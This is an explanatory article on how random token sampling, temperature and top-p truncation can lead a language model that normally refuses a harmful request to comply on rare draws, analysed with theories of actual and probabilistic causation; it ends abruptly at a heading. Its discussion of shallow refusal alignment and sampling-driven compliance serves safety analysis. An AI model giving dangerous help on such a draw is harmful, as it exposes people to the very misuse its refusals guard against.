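# Random token sampling as a cause of harmful language-model outputs

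## How a language model picks its words at random

Most language models choose what to write by random token sampling. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one by a weighted random draw. The same request can therefore get different answers. Most of the differences are harmless, but a model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may comply on a rare draw. Investigators will then want to know whether the request, the model, the sampler's settings or chance caused the harmful answer.

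### From scores to a drawn token

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes in the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and returns a probability for each token. The sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. In principle, the same text always gives the same probabilities, so chance enters only when the sampler draws a token. Each drawn token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one odd token near the start can shift all the probabilities after it.

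The probabilities come from a simpler quantity. The network gives each token a score (engineers say "logit"), which can be any number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

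Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula divides each score by the temperature, raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the result, and divides that by the total for all tokens to get the token's probability. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between scores matter.

Suppose someone sends a model a harmful request, and only two tokens can open the reply: "Sorry", with a score of 6, and "Sure", with a score of 0. A reply that opens with "Sorry" is a refusal. A reply that opens with "Sure" goes on to give the harmful help. At temperature 1, $e^6$ is about 403.4 and $e^0$ is 1, so

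$$P(\text{Sure}) = \frac{1}{403.4 + 1} \approx 0.00247,$$

or about one reply in 404. This is the harm probability of the example: the chance that this prompt, with this model and these sampling settings, yields a harmful output.

Lowering the temperature widens the gap between the scores. At 0.7 the gap of 6 becomes $6/0.7 \approx 8.57$, $e^{8.57}$ is about 5,279, and the chance of "Sure" falls to $1/5{,}280 \approx 0.00019$. At temperature 2 the gap shrinks to 3 and the chance rises to nearly 5%. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so sampling code instead takes the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. With no random draw, "Sorry" is chosen every time and the harm probability is zero.

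The example is simplified, since real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens and a reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal ten words later, but it reflects how refusals usually begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) observes that refusals tend to open with set phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and that even a model without safety training is likely to produce safe text once its output begins with one of them. In the Llama and Gemma models it examined, safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports the same limitation in most safety-training methods of its time. The first token drawn can therefore strongly affect whether a reply is safe, at least in models of that generation.

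### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, however low its score. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that absurd continuations therefore keep some probability whatever the model has learned. Each absurd token has very little, but tens of thousands of them together have enough to matter. Holtzman and colleagues call this mass of improbable candidates the "unreliable tail". If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, about 87%, of containing at least one tail token.

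Holtzman and colleagues showed the effect with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They gave it an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Random draws from the full set of probabilities soon produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole instead of drawing at random, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university.

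The usual compromise is to remove the least likely tokens before drawing one at random. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed under the name of nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$, then rescales in the same way. The size of this set varies from step to step, from a single token when that token is far more likely than the rest to hundreds when many words would fit. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every step, so when one token dominates, a large $k$ lets unsuitable tokens through, and rescaling makes them slightly more likely than before.

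In the running example, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.99753 at temperature 1. With a top-p of 0.99, "Sorry" reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler discards "Sure" and the harm probability drops to zero. With a top-p of 0.999, "Sorry" falls short of the threshold, so the sampler also keeps "Sure" and the harm probability stays at 0.00247. Both settings are ordinary; *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the threshold in the company's own systems as "typically 0.99 or 0.999".

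Truncation therefore has a sharp cutoff. With a top-p of 0.99, it falls at a score gap of about 4.6. The sampler removes "Sure" at a gap of 4.7, where its probability is 0.9%, but keeps it at its full probability of 1.1% when the gap is 4.5. As a result, two models that have learned almost the same thing can differ in whether they ever produce the harmful reply.

The sampler's code can also contain bugs. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its sampler on one type of chip occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and in August 2025 a change to the sampling code exposed a deeper fault with a similar effect. Anthropic's account describes poor answers, not dangerous ones. In the running example, however, a sampler that dropped "Sorry" would be certain to pick "Sure", the only token left, even under greedy decoding.

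Developers keep the random draw partly because answers can get worse without it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because lower values may lead to looping or weaker performance, particularly on mathematical and reasoning tasks. People who build on the models are also losing the ability to change the sampling settings. Google's documentation for newer models deprecates temperature, top-p and top-k. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and later generations will return an error. Anthropic's reference for programmers likewise rules out setting top-p or top-k on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and the tutorial site Real Python reports that those models reject any temperature but 1.0. Only the model's developer controls the sampler on such models, which is relevant to who should be held responsible for its settings.

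### Where the random numbers come from

The sampler usually gets its randomness from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks patternless. Each call to the generator computes a number from its internal state and updates the state. The seed sets the initial state. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11, which become 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875 after division by 16. It produces the same four numbers every time it starts from 7. Real generators work in a similar way with much larger numbers.

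A sampler can turn such a number into a token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. "Sorry" covers everything from 0 to 0.99753 and "Sure" covers the rest, so a value of 0.375 gives "Sorry" and a value of 0.999 gives "Sure". The toy generator could never produce "Sure", whatever its seed, because its largest value is 15/16. The random numbers that determine the choice of token are called the sampler noise.

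In principle, the prompt, model, settings and seed together determine the output, so a seed that leads to "Sure" will do so every time. Cohere, which sells access to language models, tells its customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens. In practice, a fixed seed can fail to reproduce an output, and Microsoft promises only a "best effort". The draw is random in the sense that nobody picked the number for its effect on the text, and nobody without access to the generator's state could have predicted it.

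*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates this intended randomness from an unintended kind, which comes from tiny numerical differences in how the hardware carries out the computation. Greedy decoding removes only the intended kind, so services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In this report, "the draw" refers to the intended kind and means the sampler's random choice of a single token.

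### A million requests

If a million people send the harmful request and the draws are independent, the expected number of harmful openings is a million times the harm probability.

| Sampling settings | Chance of "Sure" | Expected harmful openings in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.00247 | 2,473 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.999 | 0.00247 | 2,473 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
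| Temperature 0.7, no truncation | 0.00019 | 189 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the actual number of harmful replies in the million will fall within about 100 of 2,473 95% of the time. Each harmful reply is improbable, but it would be astonishing if the million included none. A single one can look like a freak event even though the overall rate is steady.

Tests on real models also show replies changing with the random draw, although on a coarser scale. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received different labels across the temperatures and seeds. At temperature 1 alone, 13 to 24% did. The draw does not explain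 all of this variation, because 5 to 12% of requests also changed label at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes those changes to numerical differences in the computation and to inconsistent labelling. Labels changed most for requests for copyrighted material and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, whereas in the running example a higher temperature makes compliance more likely. Larsen suspects that high-temperature sampling produced incoherent text that did not engage with the request. Compliance may also have fallen because a higher temperature makes "Sure" less likely when it is already the most likely opening.

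Five seeds are enough to find requests for which a model's responses vary noticeably. But five draws at temperature 1 have only a 1.2% chance of producing "Sure" from the model in the running example, and greedy decoding would never produce it, however often the test was repeated. This is Joshi and colleagues' main argument against judging safety from deterministic runs, which underestimated rare but dangerous outputs in their experiments. Their paper is a polemic in favour of randomness, but the calculation above supports this point.

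### One output and outputs in general

The statement "random sampling causes harmful outputs" is ambiguous. It may be about one event: this draw, on this occasion, caused this harmful reply. A cause in that sense is an actual cause. Or it may be about what tends to happen: sampling at temperature 1 produces more harmful replies than sampling at 0.7. That is a claim about general causes. (Philosophers often speak of "token causation" for the single event, where "token" means a particular instance and has nothing to do with pieces of words.)

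Neither claim follows from the other. Seat belts tend to save lives, but a seat belt can trap a driver in a burning car and be an actual cause of that driver's death. Similarly, in the running example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 multiplies the harm probability by thirteen, so in general the higher temperature causes harm, but it does not make the difference in all 2,473 harmful replies. With the tokens laid along the line as above, random numbers between 0.99753 and 0.99981 give "Sure" only at the higher temperature, while numbers above 0.99981 give "Sure" at both. In about 189 of the 2,473 cases, then, a temperature of 0.7 with the same random number would have changed nothing. An investigator cannot determine from the rates in the table whether a particular harmful reply is one of the 189.

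Three questions about that reply remain. The first is whether the random draw can be its cause, given that the same sampler, working from the same probabilities, also produced about 997,500 refusals. The second is what the model would have written if the temperature, the prompt or an earlier token had been different. The text and the probabilities are not enough to answer this, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, because the answer also depends on how the sampler turns its noise into a choice. The third is whether one harmful reply in 404 attempts shows a defect in the model or only bad luck.

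## Whether the outcome of a random draw can be a cause

One way to find out what caused an event is to write down which facts in the case depended on which others, and then to ask what would have changed if one of them had been different. Structural equations do this with a variable for each fact and an equation for each dependence. For the harmful reply in the running example, let $P$ be the prompt, $W$ the model's weights (the learned numbers inside the network), $q$ the probability of "Sorry", $N$ the sampler noise, $T$ the first token and $H$ the harm, which is 1 if the reply gives dangerous help and 0 if it doesn't. The temperature stays at 1. Then

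$$q = f(P, W)$$

$$T = \begin{cases}\text{Sorry} & \text{if } N < q\\ \text{Sure} & \text{if } N \ge q\end{cases}$$

$$H = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T = \text{Sure and } P \text{ is the harmful request}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The prompt appears again in the last equation because, if the request were harmless, "Sure" would begin a harmless answer. In the episode being explained, someone sent the harmful request, the weights gave "Sorry" its usual probability of 0.99753, and the random number generator produced 0.9990. This was above the boundary, so the sampler picked "Sure" and the harmful help followed.

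The equations run from the prompt and the noise number to the first token, and from the first token to the harm. If an engineer forced the first token to be "Sorry", the harm would disappear, but the prompt and the noise number would stay the same. Such an intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Courts use the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well unless a second potential cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Under the test, her throw is therefore not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

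The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that was meant to handle such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In words, a fact $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both $X = x$ and the outcome actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is another value $x'$, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if $X$ had been $x'$ while those other variables kept their actual values.
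- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X = x$ would have satisfied the first two conditions by itself.

AC2 is a but-for test in which some facts can be held fixed. In the bottle case, Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No fixed fact makes the bottle's survival depend on Billy's throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines a cause more generally as something that passes the but-for test on the condition that some other true statement stays true.

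The noise number satisfies all three conditions for being a cause. It was 0.9990 and the harm occurred, which satisfies AC1. If it had been 0.5, the token would have been "Sorry" and there would have been no harm, even without holding any other variable fixed, which satisfies AC2. A value of 0.9995 would still have led to the harm, but AC2 requires only one alternative that prevents it. AC3 excludes causes that include irrelevant details, such as the day of the week, and is satisfied because the noise number is a single variable.

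The prompt also meets the definition of a cause, since a harmless request would have led to a harmless reply. The weights meet it too. If further training had widened the score gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" from 6 to 8, the boundary would have moved up to 0.99966 and the number 0.9990 would have given a refusal. (A gap of 6.5 would have moved the boundary only to 0.9985, which is not enough.) The definition allows one event to have several causes. In Halpern's example, a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, and each is a cause.

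These verdicts are the same under all three versions of the definition, because Halpern proves that any single fact that passes the plain but-for test counts as a cause under each. He concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and that he can at most show that his is useful.

Freezing facts matters when a system can make more than one attempt. Suppose the first noise number produces a harmful reply, but a script would have resent the request once if the model had refused, using the next number, 0.9995. If the first number had been 0.5, the model would have refused, and the second attempt would have produced the harmful reply a few seconds later. The first number fails the but-for test, as Suzy's throw did. But the second attempt never took place, and if we freeze that fact, a first number of 0.5 would have prevented the harm. The first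 number is therefore a cause, and the second, which was never used, is not.

When a product shows two replies side by side, the probability that both open with "Sure" is about one in 164,000. If they do, changing either random number still leaves the other harmful reply on the screen. Under the modified definition, only the pair of numbers is a cause, and each number is part of that cause. Under the two earlier versions, each number is a cause by itself. Halpern thinks that what people call causes in ordinary speech often correspond to parts of causes in his sense, so the difference matters little here.

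One can argue that the draw caused the harm in the single-reply case. The sampler's number came before the harm, and with the same prompt, weights and temperature, any number below 0.99753 would have produced a refusal. An event is a cause of a later harm that depends on it in this way. Critics can still dispute whether noise is the kind of thing that can be a cause, whether the draw and the output are separate events, and whether chance explains anything.

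### Noise as part of the background

Structural models have exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values are set by equations. Under Halpern's formal definition, only endogenous variables can appear in a cause. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), which develops software for applying the definition, states explicitly that exogenous variables cannot be part of a cause. *From Checking to Inference* (2020) treats them as "given information". $N$ has no equation of its own in the equations above, so the definition, read literally, excludes it from being part of a cause.

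But the prompt and the weights have no equations either, so the same reading would remove every candidate except the probability and the token. Modellers have a routine way round this, which Halpern uses in the forest fire. One exogenous variable stands for whatever decides whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match, and the lightning and the match then become endogenous variables with simple equations of their own. The same can be done for the noise:

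$$N = g(S),$$

where $S$ is the internal state of the random-number generator and $g$ is the rule that turns the state into a number. The noise is now endogenous, and it passes the test as before. In a sampler this extra equation is more than a formal device, because it describes a line of code.

Other philosophers don't take even this step. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock models a window that breaks when Suzy throws a rock at it. Her throw is an exogenous variable in his model, but he still lists it as a candidate cause.

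The objection is right that the verdict depends on what the modeller chose to represent. An investigator whose model contains only prompts, weights and outputs will never find that the noise was a cause. Halpern regards this dependence as a strength of the framework, since the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. But an investigator modelling a sampler has a good reason to include the noise, because it is a particular number in the computer's memory that an engineer can record or change.

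### The draw and the text it belongs to

Typing "c" is part of typing "cat", not a cause of it, even though the word would not have been typed without the letter. For this reason David Lewis, whose work in the 1970s is the basis of most modern counterfactual theories of causation, restricted his theory to distinct events. A critic can argue that the random draw is likewise part of the harmful output and so can't be its cause, since drawing "Sure" is the first step in producing a text that begins with "Sure".

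The objection is right to reject one claim, that the token "Sure" caused the reply of which it is the first word. The equations don't reveal this mistake, because a modeller who uses one variable for the word and another for the text that contains it will find a perfect but-for dependence between them. The modeller has to check that the variables stand for separate events.

Other causal claims still hold. The noise number is not part of the text, so it is distinct from the token that depends on it. The generator computes the number before the sampler picks a token, and the same 0.9990 could have selected a different word after a different prompt. The token is also distinct from the words that come after it. In the example, "Sure" is harmless by itself. The harm lies in the later words, and the model computed their probabilities from a text that already contained "Sure".

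Lewis considered a similar process, a loudspeaker that howls from feedback. Each later part of the howl depends on an earlier part, but the howl as a whole doesn't cause itself. A language model's reply has the same structure. Asking what role its first token played in causing "the output" is misleading, because "the output" includes both that token and its effects.

The hardest case is an output of one token. Suppose an AI agent is asked to confirm the deletion of a folder and answers "yes". The token is the whole output, so it can't be the output's cause. But the random number used to sample the token still caused it, and the token caused the loss of the files. A careful statement about such an incident would name the random number as a cause and the deletion as its effect, and would not call the outcome of the draw the cause of the answer.

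### Explaining an improbable outcome

Saying that an event happened by chance can sound like admitting that nothing explains it. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. By that standard, the prompt, the weights and the temperature explain each refusal, which had a probability of 99.753%, but not the harmful reply.

Few philosophers now hold that an explanation must show that the outcome was probable. The usual counterexample is paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most of those people never develop it, yet syphilis is clearly part of the explanation when one does. Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation should list the factors that change the outcome's probability, whether or not the resulting probability is high. Peter Railton proposed explaining an improbable event by calculating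 its small probability from the mechanism that produced it, then adding that it occurred. Michael Strevens has defended part of the older view, arguing that higher probabilities can explain better than lower ones.

Railton's account fits the example well. A score gap of 6 at temperature 1 gives "Sure" a probability of 0.00247, and on this occasion "Sure" came up. If the event were the decay of a single radioactive atom, most physicists would say there was nothing to add. With a sampler, someone who has the random number can explain the harmful reply further. The number was 0.9990 and the boundary was 0.99753, so the reply had to open with "Sure". That would satisfy even Hempel, because the probability of the outcome given the random number is 1.

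Whether an answer explains anything also depends on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a man has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knew about the asbestos will not accept it as an explanation, although it is still a cause of the cancer. Similarly, a random draw can be a cause of a harmful output even when mentioning it is uninformative. An engineer who knows that a product samples at temperature 1 learns nothing from the words "random draw", while a customer who believed that the model always refused learns a great deal.

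The objection might still seem to work if causes had to make their effects inevitable. The same prompt and weights nearly always lead to a refusal, so they did not make the harmful reply inevitable. Anscombe (2002), in *Causality and Determination*, a lecture first given in Cambridge in 1971, attacked the assumption that causation is a kind of necessary connection. In her view, an effect comes from its causes, even if the same causes might have led to nothing. In one of her examples, borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter that may or may not register enough radiation to set it off. If the bomb explodes, the person who set it up caused the explosion, although nothing guaranteed it. Steward (2022), in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, accepts Anscombe's conclusion and argues that it still matters, even though most popular theories of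 causation are now probabilistic.

On Anscombe's view, a cause need not make its effect inevitable, so the prompt and the weights can be causes of the one harmful reply even though they also produced many refusals. Many probabilistic theories instead require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, a test better suited to settings such as the temperature. The random number used in sampling can count as a cause even without Anscombe's view, because together with the prompt, the weights and the settings, it made the harmful token inevitable.

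### Chance in a deterministic machine

The pseudo-random generator's state determined that the next number would be 0.9990. A sceptic may conclude that no chance was involved, and that it is therefore confused to speak of a random cause.

The claim that the draw caused the harm doesn't depend on the draw being truly random. A falling domino causes its neighbour to fall even if physics fixed the whole sequence in advance, and Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of causation for deterministic systems. But determinism adds earlier causes: if the noise number is a cause of the harm, so are the state of the generator and the seed from which it started. On a system where many users share one generator, the list of causes could become absurd. Another customer's request, answered a moment earlier, would have used up numbers and changed which one came next, so by the but-for test that unrelated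 request could be a cause of the harmful reply.

If the outcome was already settled, as the sceptic argues, it is unclear what the harm probability of 0.00247 measures. Schaffer argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that a deterministic world has no objective chances other than 0 and 1. He reasons that chance must fit with rational belief, possibility, the laws of nature and causation, among other things, and that in a deterministic world only 0 and 1 do. On this view, the chance of "Sure" was 1 once the generator's state was settled, and 0.00247 would measure how strongly an observer who hasn't seen the state should expect a harmful output.

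Glynn (2010) defends the opposite view in *Deterministic Chance*, arguing that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws that would hold even in a deterministic world, and that the probabilities in those laws play the role of chances. *Deterministic Chance* resolves the apparent conflict with determinism by treating chance as relative to a level of description. Christian List and Marcus Pivato also defend higher-level chances. On this view, the chance of "Sure" was 1 at the level of generator states and 0.00247 at the level of prompts, weights and settings. Both chances are equally facts about the system.

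The choice between these views has little effect on an investigation, because both sides expect the same number of harmful openings in a million requests and agree that the number 0.9990 led to this one. Glynn's account better fits how engineers use the harm probability, which they treat as a property of a model that they can measure and reduce. But Schaffer could describe the same practice as managing a frequency, and the sampler's code gives no reason to prefer either account. If a system takes its seeds from physical noise, whether the outcome was settled in advance becomes a question for physics, but the equations don't change.

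### Models with no noise variable

The discussion so far has assumed that the noise is a separate thing with its own value, which is doubtful for many chance events. Suppose a patient dies of a disease after her doctors decide not to give her a treatment that works for some patients but not others. A deterministic model must contain a hidden fact that settles whether the treatment would have saved her. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that there may be no such fact, and that we can truthfully say only that she might or might not have recovered.

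His alternative is an equation that yields a set of possible values where the usual kind yields one. In the running example the noise variable disappears, and the equation for the token becomes

$$T \in \{\text{Sorry}, \text{Sure}\} \quad \text{if } P \text{ is the harmful request and } W \text{ the actual weights.}$$

Once the model has answered "Sure" to this request, Beckers narrows the equation for this episode so that the same prompt and weights can yield only "Sure". For a different prompt or different weights, the equation still allows every output possible for that input.

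In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) builds a definition of actual cause on this basis. An outcome depends on a fact if the outcome might have been different had the fact been different. To handle cases like that of Suzy and Billy, the definition also allows this dependence to hold in a simplified version of the model, with some causal links removed. For instance, without the link from Billy's rock to the bottle, the model no longer determines whether the bottle breaks when Suzy's rock misses, so the bottle might have stayed whole without her throw. The prompt, the weights and the first token all count as causes of the harmful reply without any simplification, because a different prompt would have prevented the harm, different weights might have, and a different first token would certainly have.

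The noise is not on the list because the model doesn't contain it. Picking "Sure" is still an event with causes and effects, but nothing explains why "Sure" was picked instead of "Sorry". To that extent, Beckers's models support the critic who thinks a chance outcome has no complete explanation.

Dropping the noise also changes some counterfactual judgements. Slightly worse weights, with a score gap of 5, would have raised the harm probability from 0.00247 to 0.0067. With the noise held at 0.9990, the worse model would also have produced "Sure", because the noise is above its boundary of 0.9933. In Beckers's causal model, which omits the noise, both outcomes are possible again under the worse weights, so it is true that the harm might not have happened if the language model had been worse. That sounds odd, but it is hard to call it false if there really was no noise value.

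Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, disagrees with Beckers about whether a random outcome could have been different if the same action had been taken. In Barbero's example, Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. Barbero holds that if she had tossed it, it could have landed either way, because an intervention that makes Alice toss replaces the toss that actually took place. Beckers replies that this is a prediction about another toss, and that if Alice had done exactly what she did, the coin would have landed heads. In this report's running example, Barbero's rule implies that the model might have refused if the user had sent the request they actually sent. Beckers's rule excludes this possibility, and it is closer to what an investigator means when asking about one particular episode.

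In *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) split each event into an agent's action and a reaction by the environment that the agent can't control. For example, a robot moves to a risky place, and the environment determines whether it becomes vulnerable. An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause in every way events could have unfolded, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in some of them. If a user sends a harmful request to a language model, then before anyone sees the reply, sending the request is only a possible cause of harm. The random draw would be the environment's reaction, which the framework treats as part of the event, with no causal role apart from the request.

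Someone with access to the machine running a sampler has little reason to leave the sampler's noise out of a causal model. Beckers recommends giving chance no variable of its own when the facts that settle an outcome can't be separated out neatly, or when practical limits force the modeller to proceed as if they couldn't. He would model a thrower who sometimes misses by letting the throw hit or miss, with no extra variable for accuracy. That is sensible because nobody can read off a throw's "accuracy" in advance and set it to another value. A sampler's noise is different, because the program stores it as a number and the rule connecting it to the token is known. The same is true of samplers that use a separate random number for each candidate token, known as Gumbel noise.

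A customer who has only the text of the reply cannot know the noise, and Beckers's models describe what can be known. He has developed a version that gives each possible value a probability, so the customer could say that weights with a score gap of 8 would have reduced the chance of harm to 0.0003. He has not yet extended his definition of actual cause to that version. *Actual Causality*, the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Halpern's book of the same name, explains that Halpern instead "pulls out" the probabilities, leaving a collection of deterministic cases to which the ordinary definition applies. A sampler works in nearly the same way, since the generator supplies the number and everything after it is deterministic.

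### Refusals have draws too

The definition that makes the draw a cause of the harmful reply also makes it a cause of harmless ones. Take a refusal for which the noise number was 0.375. Had the number been 0.9990, the model would have complied, so 0.375 is an actual cause of the refusal. The same holds for every other refusal. If every reply has its draw among its causes, an investigator learns almost nothing from finding that the draw was a cause of a particular harmful reply.

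But under greedy decoding or a top-p of 0.99, this model refuses whatever the noise, so the noise does not cause the refusal. In longer replies, whether a draw counts as a cause depends largely on how one describes the effect. Nearly all of the 200 draws in a 200-token reply may be causes of its exact wording. Far fewer need be causes of its being harmful, because a different draw at most steps might only have swapped one harmless connecting word for another. The claim that a particular draw caused the harm is therefore informative and can be false.

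The short example also requires the idea of normality. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concluded that structural equations alone can't capture people's causal judgements, and he combined them with assumptions about what is normal. His later paper illustrates why. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Under the modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause of the survival, which strikes many people as wrong because the survival was to be expected all along. The version with normality considers only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing fails that condition, so the antidote no longer counts as part of a cause.

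If "normal" means "frequent", the same rule treats the harmful reply and the refusals differently. Showing that 0.9990 caused the harm requires imagining a number below 0.99753, which the generator produces 403 times out of 404. This is more normal than what happened, so the draw counts as a cause. Showing that 0.375 caused a refusal requires imagining a number from the top quarter of one percent. This is less normal than what happened, so the draw doesn't count as a cause.

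This agrees with how people talk, since nobody blames luck for an ordinary refusal, but it relies on a debatable reading of "normal". If the model complied half the time, complying and refusing would be equally frequent, and the draw would again be a cause of every reply. And if "normal" means what the developer intended, a model that never answers this request with "Sure" may be more normal than the released one. The weights then also pass the stricter test, so they remain a cause of the harmful reply alongside the draw. Unlike the noise number, the weights could have been tested by the developer before anyone sent the request.

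## Temperature and other settings as causes that change the chance of harm

People at a software company choose the temperature, but nobody chooses the noise number for each reply. In the running example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 makes harm about thirteen times as likely. The model still refuses nearly every time, so if the temperature is a cause of harm, it is because it makes harm more likely, not because it guarantees it.

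### Causes that raise a probability

Theories of probabilistic causation build on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) begins with the simplest version, on which $C$ is a cause of $E$ just in case

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not } C).$$

In one sense, $C$ is a cause of $E$ if $E$ is more probable when $C$ happens than when it doesn't. Smoking is a cause of lung cancer in this sense, although many smokers never develop it.

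The simple version counts some things as causes that aren't. Suppose a chat app shows a "creative mode" badge whenever it samples at temperature 1. Harm is more probable when the badge is displayed, but removing the badge would not prevent any harm. Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes therefore added two conditions: $C$ must come before $E$, and no event at or before the time of $C$ may "screen off" $C$ from $E$, that is, make $C$ irrelevant to the probability of $E$. The temperature screens off the badge, because among requests sampled at temperature 1 the badge makes no difference to how often harm follows. The token "Sure" screens off the temperature in the same way, but it comes after the temperature is chosen, so it counts as a step between cause and effect.

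Comparing logs can also obscure a real cause. Suppose a story-writing app samples at temperature 1, and 1% of its requests are the harmful one. A security tool samples at 0.7, and half of its requests are the harmful one. The app produces harm in about 25 of every million requests and the tool in about 95. Harm is rarer at the higher temperature, even though the higher temperature makes harm thirteen times as likely when the harmful request is made. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Judea Pearl concludes from it that the probabilities in a theory of causation should describe what happens when someone sets $C$, not what happens in cases where $C$ is merely present.

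Ellery Eells dealt with the problem by holding the other causes of $E$ fixed. In his account, $C$ is a positive cause of $E$ if it raises the probability of $E$ in every background context, meaning every combination of the other relevant causes. It is a negative cause if it lowers the probability in every context, and a mixed cause if its effect varies. A higher temperature makes "Sure" more likely on requests where "Sorry" has the higher score and less likely where "Sure" does, so temperature is a mixed cause of harm across everything that users ask a model.

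John Dupré thought Eells's requirement was too strict. If a rare gene made smoking protective for its few carriers, smoking would no longer be a positive cause of lung cancer in the whole population by Eells's standard, yet doctors would still say that it causes cancer. Dupré would use the average effect in a representative sample instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a disagreement about how to use the word "cause", which seems fair. But anyone measuring a model has to choose between the effect on each prompt and the average effect across prompts, and the two often differ in experiments.

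A setting with many possible values raises a further difficulty, because "not $C$" could mean anything. Temperature 1 is thirteen times as dangerous as 0.7 in the running example, but far safer than 2, where the harm probability is 4.7%. Hitchcock, in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, proposes that causal claims convey information about a whole function of probabilities. Here the function is

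$$P(\text{harm} \mid T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6/T}},$$

which climbs from near 0 at low temperatures towards one half at very high ones. "Temperature 1 caused the harm" is incomplete until someone adds "rather than 0.7".

These theories mostly concern general causes. For single events, David Lewis proposed in 1986 that $e$ depends causally on $c$ if both happened and the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$. He counted $c$ as a cause of $e$ if a chain of such dependences links them. Someone set the temperature to 1, which gave the harmful reply a chance of 0.00247. If they had left it at 0.7, the chance would have been 0.00019, so on Lewis's account the choice of temperature is a cause of this particular reply. Lewis didn't believe in chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, so anyone who applies his account to a pseudo-random generator needs the higher-level chances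 that Glynn defends.

### Harm that follows a safer choice

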